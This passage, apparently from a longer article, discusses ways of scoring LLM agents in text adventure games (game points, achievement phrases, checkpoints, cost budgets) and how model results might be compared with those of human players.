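Other points are easy to earn. In the Balances runs from the previous section, the player earned its first 10 points by examining some furniture and oats. TextWorld's cooking games give one point for picking up an ingredient, and an agent keeps that point even if it then burns the ingredient and loses. A low score may therefore come entirely from actions that anyone would take in the first few minutes.

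Points also don't measure what the agent has found out. An agent that works out how a machine operates through careful testing gets no points until it uses the machine to do something the game's author chose to reward. An agent that recalls the answer from a walkthrough gets the same points sooner. Counting only finished games is even stricter. By that standard, all three of the Claude Fable 5 trials in *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* are failures, although the model worked out the rotating room in two of them.

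### Counting achievements instead

An experimenter can score progress with a new list of achievements. *Evaluating LLMs Playing Text Adventures*, a blog post on Entropic Thoughts, does this with a short script. For each game, the blogger lists phrases that the game prints when the player does something useful, and the script counts each phrase once. In 9:05, "Click." shows that the player has answered the phone, and "You get out of bed" shows that the player has got up. The model isn't told about the list and has a limited number of turns, 40 in 9:05.

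Counting achievements separates models on a game where every early agent scored zero. In 9:05, Grok 4 earned 86% of the achievements, GPT-4o 53% and o3-mini 20%. The percentages have no absolute meaning, though. Many games branch early and nobody can visit every branch in the time allowed, so 100% may be impossible. The blogger tries to put about the same number of achievements on each branch, so that a model can't score well just by happening to choose a branch with more of them.

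Single runs were a poor basis for ranking models. Gemini 2.5 Flash played seven games six times each, and its scores in 9:05 ranged from 53% to 86%, a range that includes most of the tested models' scores. Its scores ranged from 0% to 71% in the game So Far, but only from 40% to 46% in Lost Pig, which begins more linearly. The blogger had also tuned the prompt by watching Claude 4 Sonnet play 9:05, and Sonnet's lead shrank when more games were added.

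Entropic Thoughts' *Updated LLM Benchmark (Gemini 3 Flash)* replaces the turn limit with a budget of about $0.15 per run. The script enforces the budget by limiting how many words a model may write, with a lower limit for more expensive models. Each model played at least 18 times across nine games, and the blogger graded it from 0 to 1 relative to the others. The score therefore measures value for money. Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays well without a budget limit, but here it gets too few turns to make progress. Grok 4.1 Fast, which is cheap and writes little, came out near the top.

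In the same post, the blogger tested how the number of achievements grows with run length by giving Gemini 3 Flash between a quarter and four times the normal budget. The count rose with the logarithm of the number of turns, so each doubling added about the same number of achievements. Later achievements may have taken more turns because the agent slowed down or because few were left to earn. In the earlier post, the blogger had placed the achievements near the start of each game because the runs were short.

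In June 2026, *GLM 5.2 playing text adventures* used this method on five games, with 17 attempts per model. Gemini 3 Flash earned just over eight achievements in a typical attempt, and GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, earned 15% fewer. The blogger left out Zork because its walkthroughs are in the training data. Newer games are easier to use here than in *TALES*, since the method needs only a game the blogger has played and a list of phrases.

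### Three measures of one run

*TextQuests* scores progress in a third way, by checkpoints. The score for a game is the largest share of checkpoints that the agent completed at any point in the run. Every successful player has to reach all of them, so the score, unlike an achievement list, gives no credit for optional branches.

The lighthouse run from the first section shows how much the choice matters. The agent tried the locked locker, found the lamp room, took the key, opened the locker, took the match and then wasted it. The lists of checkpoints and achievements below are invented.

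| Measure | What earns credit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Game points | Reaching the Lamp Room (1), opening the locker (1), lighting the lamp (2) | 2 of 4, or 50% |
| Checkpoints | Reaching the Lamp Room, taking the key, opening the locker, taking the match, lighting the lamp | 4 of 5, or 80% |
| Achievements | The replies "The locker is locked", "A great lamp stands here" and "The locker swings open", and the reply to lighting the lamp | 3 of 4, or 75% |

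Only the achievement list rewards the agent for learning that the locker was locked. None of the three measures reflects that the agent can no longer win, which is the most important fact about the run. An agent that had stopped one command earlier, with the match still in its hand, would have the same three scores.

TextWorld could supply the missing information for its own games, because it can tell whether a winning sequence of commands still exists. Most hand-written games have no such check. A rough substitute would be to give the final position to someone who knows the solution and see whether they can finish the game from there.

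Checkpoints and achievements also take more work to set up than points, since someone has to play each game and decide what matters in it. It makes sense to keep reporting points even where a better measure exists, because they come with the game and benchmark designers can't adjust them to favour a model.

### How people would do

*TALES* compares models with a walkthrough, which was written by someone who already knew the answers and includes no exploration or wrong turns. A person playing Zork I for the first time would probably fall well short of the walkthrough's 29.1% after 100 commands. These results don't show whether GPT-6 Astra's 24.9% across Jericho is better or worse than an ordinary player would score.

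The Entropic Thoughts blogger expects that even a skilled human player might score zero on the achievement test, because people take their time enjoying the surroundings. Telling them to score as much as possible in 100 commands would change how they play, so a fair comparison would have to give people and models the same instructions.

Some studies have tested human players on smaller games. Sixteen people tidied houses in TextWorld Commonsense using close to the minimum number of commands, and students competed with agents in *Learn2Play Bench*. Eleven people played Jericho games for *EMemBench*, but that comparison was about what they remembered afterwards.

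*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes GameWorld, a benchmark outside text adventures that includes human scores for comparison. It has 170 tasks in 34 games, with at most 100 actions per task. A novice completed 55.3% of the tasks and an expert 77.1%. Counting partial progress, they scored 64.1% and 82.6%. The expert's result shows that someone can play well under that limit and still fail almost a quarter of the tasks, which readers could not have guessed from the models' scores. The human scores are rough because each comes from a single person.

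A similar study of Jericho would need people who hadn't played the games, some experienced with the genre and some not. They would play without saving or looking anything up, and the researchers would record their scores after 100 and 500 commands. Players should probably be allowed to take notes and draw maps, because the models can see the whole transcript. Long games would make the study expensive, but the 20 short ones would be a practical start. GPT-6 Astra's 98% on those games might be far above what newcomers achieve in 500 commands, and part of that advantage would come from the model having read about the games beforehand.
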